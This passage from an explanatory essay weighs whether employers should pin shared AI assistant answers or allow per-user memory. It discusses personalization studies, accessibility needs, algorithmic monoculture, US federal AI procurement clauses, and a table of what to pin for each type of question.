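Another argument for pinning is coordination. *AI agents are learning on the job* (2026), a VentureBeat report by Emilia David, says that when one employee corrects an AI agent, the correction doesn't carry over to a colleague who opens the same tool. Each member of a team "effectively trains a different version of the same agent". Sriharsha Chintalapani, a co-founder of the company Collate, told VentureBeat that people who understand a task well also give the agent better feedback, which it remembers. If so, experts' results will keep improving while beginners fall further behind.

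The evidence for this argument is thin. The report's main source is Asana, which sells a product with shared memory. Asana says that 75% of knowledge workers use AI at work but only 5% of companies report productivity gains. Separate memories are only one of many possible reasons for this, and the first figure counts workers while the second counts companies. A VentureBeat survey is somewhat more relevant. It found that 57% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to missing or inconsistent context (Kerner, 2026, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*). But context can be missing or inconsistent even when only one person uses the agent.

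The coordination argument also supports sharing memories rather than turning them off. If Ana corrects the dinner limit, Ben benefits only if the product stores her correction where his account can use it. Even then, their answers may differ. *How AI Teammates Build Memory* (Asana, 2026) explains that Asana's agent can use a memory only if the person who started the task has access to the work that produced it. When Ben starts a task, the agent therefore can't use anything it learned in a project only Ana can open.

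### The case against pinning

Personalization can save people work, such as having to explain the same template every week. Asana's *AI Agents Built for Teams* argues that a deterministic system would suit the teams that match its designers' assumptions and fail all the others. Asana has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is also about differences between teams, so two colleagues on one team could still share the same settings.

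How much personalization helps is uncertain. In the study that compared answers with and without memory, people preferred the ones with memory only slightly more often, even when the model used memory cautiously. Akbulut and colleagues studied the effects over several days. They randomly assigned people to a model with no personal information, a model with summaries of their earlier sessions, or a model with a summary of a long survey they had filled in. They registered their main tests in advance and analyzed results from 992 people who completed all five sessions.

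The table shows how the two personalized groups differed from the group without personalization, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Model with past sessions | Model with survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the model as personalized | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Felt close to the model, averaged over the sessions | 0.03 | 0.08 |
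| Willing to follow its advice after the first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Accepted impossible suggestions | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Accepted plausible suggestions | 0.17* | 0.10 |
| Regretted what they had shared or decided | 0.08 | 0.13 |

People clearly noticed the personalization, but it had little effect on most of the study's measures, and it didn't make the model seem more useful or competent. Time had a larger effect, with closeness to the model rising by 0.19 standard deviations per session in all three groups. Turning memory off therefore probably wouldn't stop employees from becoming attached to a model.

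The exception is that personalization initially made people less willing to follow advice. In the first session, the model that would later receive summaries had none yet, only the instruction to personalize, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. In the group with survey answers, about half the gap had closed by the fifth session.

The trial was designed to detect effects of about 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones. It also covered relationship advice, so it didn't test workplace benefits such as remembering a report template. People whose model remembered past sessions began to reveal personal details at a faster rate than the group without personalization. This finding was exploratory and the effect was small (0.08 per session), but if employees did the same, their profiles would grow further apart and contain more private information.

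Accessibility is a stronger objection to pinning than average usefulness, because a feature that helps few people may be essential to them. An employee who uses a screen reader may need answers without tables, and one with dyslexia may need short paragraphs. In Copilot, an administrator who turns off personalization also turns off custom instructions, so these employees would have to repeat their needs in every chat. Many countries require employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, and a ban on all stored preferences could conflict with that duty. These needs are a reason to leave format unpinned, but not to keep a remembered dinner limit in the prompt.

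Staff may also resent central control, with some reason. Whoever writes the organization's instructions can influence what everyone learns about overtime, complaints or trade unions. If employees can't see those instructions, as with Claude, they may suspect a slant even when there is none. An employer that pins answers on such subjects should publish the instructions and link each answer to the policy or law behind it.

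Employees who dislike the official model can use another one. *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work* (Lorica, 2026) cites monitoring data showing that Muse, Meta's personal agent, accessed corporate data at 6% of companies on the day it launched and at 39% within six weeks. The data don't show why employees used it, and many probably wanted an agent that could do more rather than one that remembered them. Still, if a company's own model forgets everything, some staff may take their questions to a personal agent, whose memory the company can't pin or audit.

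### One error for everyone

The last objection is that pinning spreads mistakes. A mistake that would have affected only Ana can affect her whole team. For example, Tencent's Team Memory, released in a test version in August 2026, lets a team's agents read from a common store. Kerner points out that its documentation covers who owns each memory and which version is current, but not how to correct a wrong fact that other agents have already used. The documentation also has no procedure for handling two memories that contradict each other.

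Suppose 100 employees ask the same question, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of employees who get a wrong answer averages 10 and is usually between 4 and 16. If everyone gets one pinned answer with the same 10% chance of error, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that all 100 do. Pinning by itself therefore keeps the average at 10 wrong answers but concentrates them in the cases where the pinned answer is wrong.

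For a dinner limit, 100 wrong answers do roughly ten times as much harm as 10. For an evacuation threshold, they could do far more than ten times the harm, because no one in the building would know the right threshold. The organization should therefore check a pinned answer more carefully than any individual answer, which is feasible because there is only one to check.

A shared error is also easier to find. Suppose that one in 50 people who get a wrong answer reports it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, if 100 people get the wrong answer, but only 18% if 10 people do. One correction then fixes the answer for everyone. But colleagues can no longer discover the mistake by comparing answers.

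When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) mathematically models firms competing for the same job applicants. Each firm may do better by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgment, yet the firms' hires can be worse overall if they all adopt it. The second firm to hire chooses from the same ranking as the first, so it can repeat mistakes that a separate ranking might have corrected.

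*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious moral wrong, but that using an arbitrary algorithm can be if many employers rely on it and it excludes the same person everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. If two independent systems each fail 10% of people, both fail the same person 1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, both fail the same person 10% of the time, which is ten times the rate expected by chance.

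These arguments mostly don't apply to policy questions inside one firm. Ana and Ben should get the same leave figure. The firm also already has a monoculture, since all its staff use the same model. In the study of brand recommendations, about four-fifths of the disagreement between personas would have occurred with a single persona, so removing the personas would have reduced variety only a little. The variety that comes from memory also doesn't correct mistakes. If Ben has a false belief, his profile may contain it too, which makes the model a poor source of a second opinion for him.

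Monoculture is a danger when many employees judge the same people or the same problem. Suppose ten managers at a company use the model to screen applications for their teams. If the model undervalues people who changed careers, all ten may reject an applicant who did so, much as Creel and Hellman fear. Similarly, if five analysts each ask the model for a sales forecast, they may seem to agree independently when they all consulted the same source. Personal memory is a poor remedy because it would make an applicant's chances depend on what each manager once told the model. It would be better to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's, or to use models from different developers.

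### US procurement rules

Procurement rules are relevant to whether US federal agencies should pin behavior, because they require models to be truthful and neutral. An executive order of July 2025 established the requirement. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply it in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires them to include two principles in new contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it must not manipulate answers in favor of an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

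The memo does not require a model to give every user the same answer. Its exception for prompted judgments implies that answers may differ when users ask for different things. The memo covers what agencies buy, not what private employers do, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a contract clause that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint, unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. Contractors must also test for bias, where feasible with pairs of prompts. Such a test varies the prompt but not the user. For instance, it might compare the model's jokes about a politician from each party.

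Suppose a model infers from an employee's old chats that she is conservative, and describes a tax proposal more favorably to her than to a colleague. The clause would seem to forbid this, because she never requested a conservative perspective. If her custom instructions asked for one, they would probably count as an explicit request. This is an interpretation, because the clause doesn't mention memory or profiles.

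The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for agencies across the government, has since chosen looser wording. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA's final contract clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, lists chatbots and productivity tools among the products the clause covers. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

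The idea that these rules require one answer for everyone is therefore only an interpretation, though part of it follows from the duty to be truthful. If a model tells one employee that a form is due on Friday and another that it is due on Monday, at least one answer is false. But the duty allows two true answers with different emphasis, and the rules require only "reasonable efforts", which don't guarantee a result. The rules may help auditors more directly, because the new clause gives contractors seven days to report material changes that increase bias or make answers less truthful, and it lets the government run its own tests.

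### Pinning only some things

A middle position is to pin facts, safety rules and company policy but let style and personal work vary. Some vendors already sell products for both shared and personal use. UC Today reports that Asana offers a personal assistant called Dash alongside its shared team agents.

The position works well when the parts of a request are easy to separate. If Ben asks for a funny note to his team about the new dinner limit, the limit and the date come from the policy, and the jokes can suit Ben. One way to do this is to restyle a neutral draft, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose.

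A question such as "Should I move to the Lisbon office?" is harder. The answer depends on both company policy, such as the longer parental leave in Lisbon, and Ana's life, such as her partner's job. Even if the model takes every fact from the policy documents, it has to choose which facts to mention. If its memory of Ana contains only that she wants a promotion, it might leave out the parental leave. HR could list the facts that any answer about a transfer must include, but it can't do this for every question.

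Refund requests mix categories in another way, because they affect someone outside the company. Ben asks how to reply to an important client who wants a refund after 40 days, but the policy allows only 30. His profile shows that he puts good relationships first. The model can use that to decide how warmly to word the reply, but not whether to offer the refund. If managers can grant exceptions, the model should tell any salesperson who asks.

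In all these cases the organization has to pin parts of an answer, not the whole answer. To decide which parts, it can ask whether a colleague with the same relevant facts would be misled or act wrongly if the model told them something different. By this test, it has to pin the refund period but can let the tone of the reply vary.

The person who owns a policy, such as the head of HR for leave, is probably the best choice to decide which behavior to pin, as long as staff can object when pinning gets in their way. Employees are badly placed to decide because they often don't know that a rule exists. Leaving the decision to the model is risky because too many of a user's traits affect its answers. A central IT department will tend to pin too much, since it gets blamed for wrong answers but not for the time people lose when the model can't remember anything.

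The software still has to recognize which questions concern policy. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 questions do, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. The software will miss 10 policy questions and pin 45 others by mistake, so a third of the questions it pins won't need pinning. This is tolerable if pinning only makes the model take company rules from documents and ignore remembered ones, but if pinning sends people to HR, the people who asked those 45 questions will wait for help they didn't need.

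### Telling staff that an answer was personalized

If Ana doesn't know that a memory affected her answer, she can't correct the memory or warn Ben that his answer may differ. Asana's product shows which memories its agent received for a task and lets users delete them. In Asana's example, someone wonders why a report has an unexpected format and finds that the agent learned the format from a colleague's feedback the week before.

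Such a list shows what the model received, but only a comparison with answers written without the memory could show what changed the answer. People will stop reading the notices if every answer carries one, and a notice that mentions a health condition could embarrass someone who is sharing a screen. The participants in Akbulut and colleagues' trial noticed personalization without a label, but they were rating a model instructed to use information about them. People are less likely to notice an option that the model left out.

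A notice is most useful when the profile affects something the employee will act on. The model could write, "You get 8 weeks, because your start date was four months ago. After 12 months you would get 20." Tom can then see at once if the fact the answer depends on is wrong. For tone and layout, a page where people can view and edit their preferences is enough.

### What to pin for each type of question

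In this table, stakes are high if a wrong answer could make someone lose money or their job, harm their health, or commit the organization to something it can't easily reverse.

| Type of question | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Company rule that is the same for everyone | Take the rule from current documents, never from memory. Leave style open. | Show an approved answer word for word. |
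| Company rule that depends on the asker | Use facts from staff records and state them in the answer. | Cover every case in an approved answer, and have HR confirm the individual's case. |
| Safety | Pin the warnings. Allow extra ones for a known risk, such as an allergy. | Pin the thresholds and emergency steps. Let only verified training change who may do the work. |
| General facts | Don't treat stored beliefs as evidence. Leave style open. | Also require a source, and answer without the profile. |
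| Advice on the employee's own choices | Leave open. | Pin the facts and the main options. Let the employee's stated wishes affect the recommendation, and show which memories the model used. |
| Judgments about other people | Pin the criteria and leave out the asker's opinions of the person. | Also have people record their own judgments first. |
| Drafting, layout and reading needs | Leave open. | Leave the format open, but check the facts before anyone sends the text. |

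Some questions will belong in different columns at different companies. A $60 dinner limit is a low-stakes rule for most staff, but it belongs in the high-stakes column if the company dismisses people for false expense claims. The policy's owner should choose the column before an employee asks, because the question won't include how strictly the company enforces the rule.
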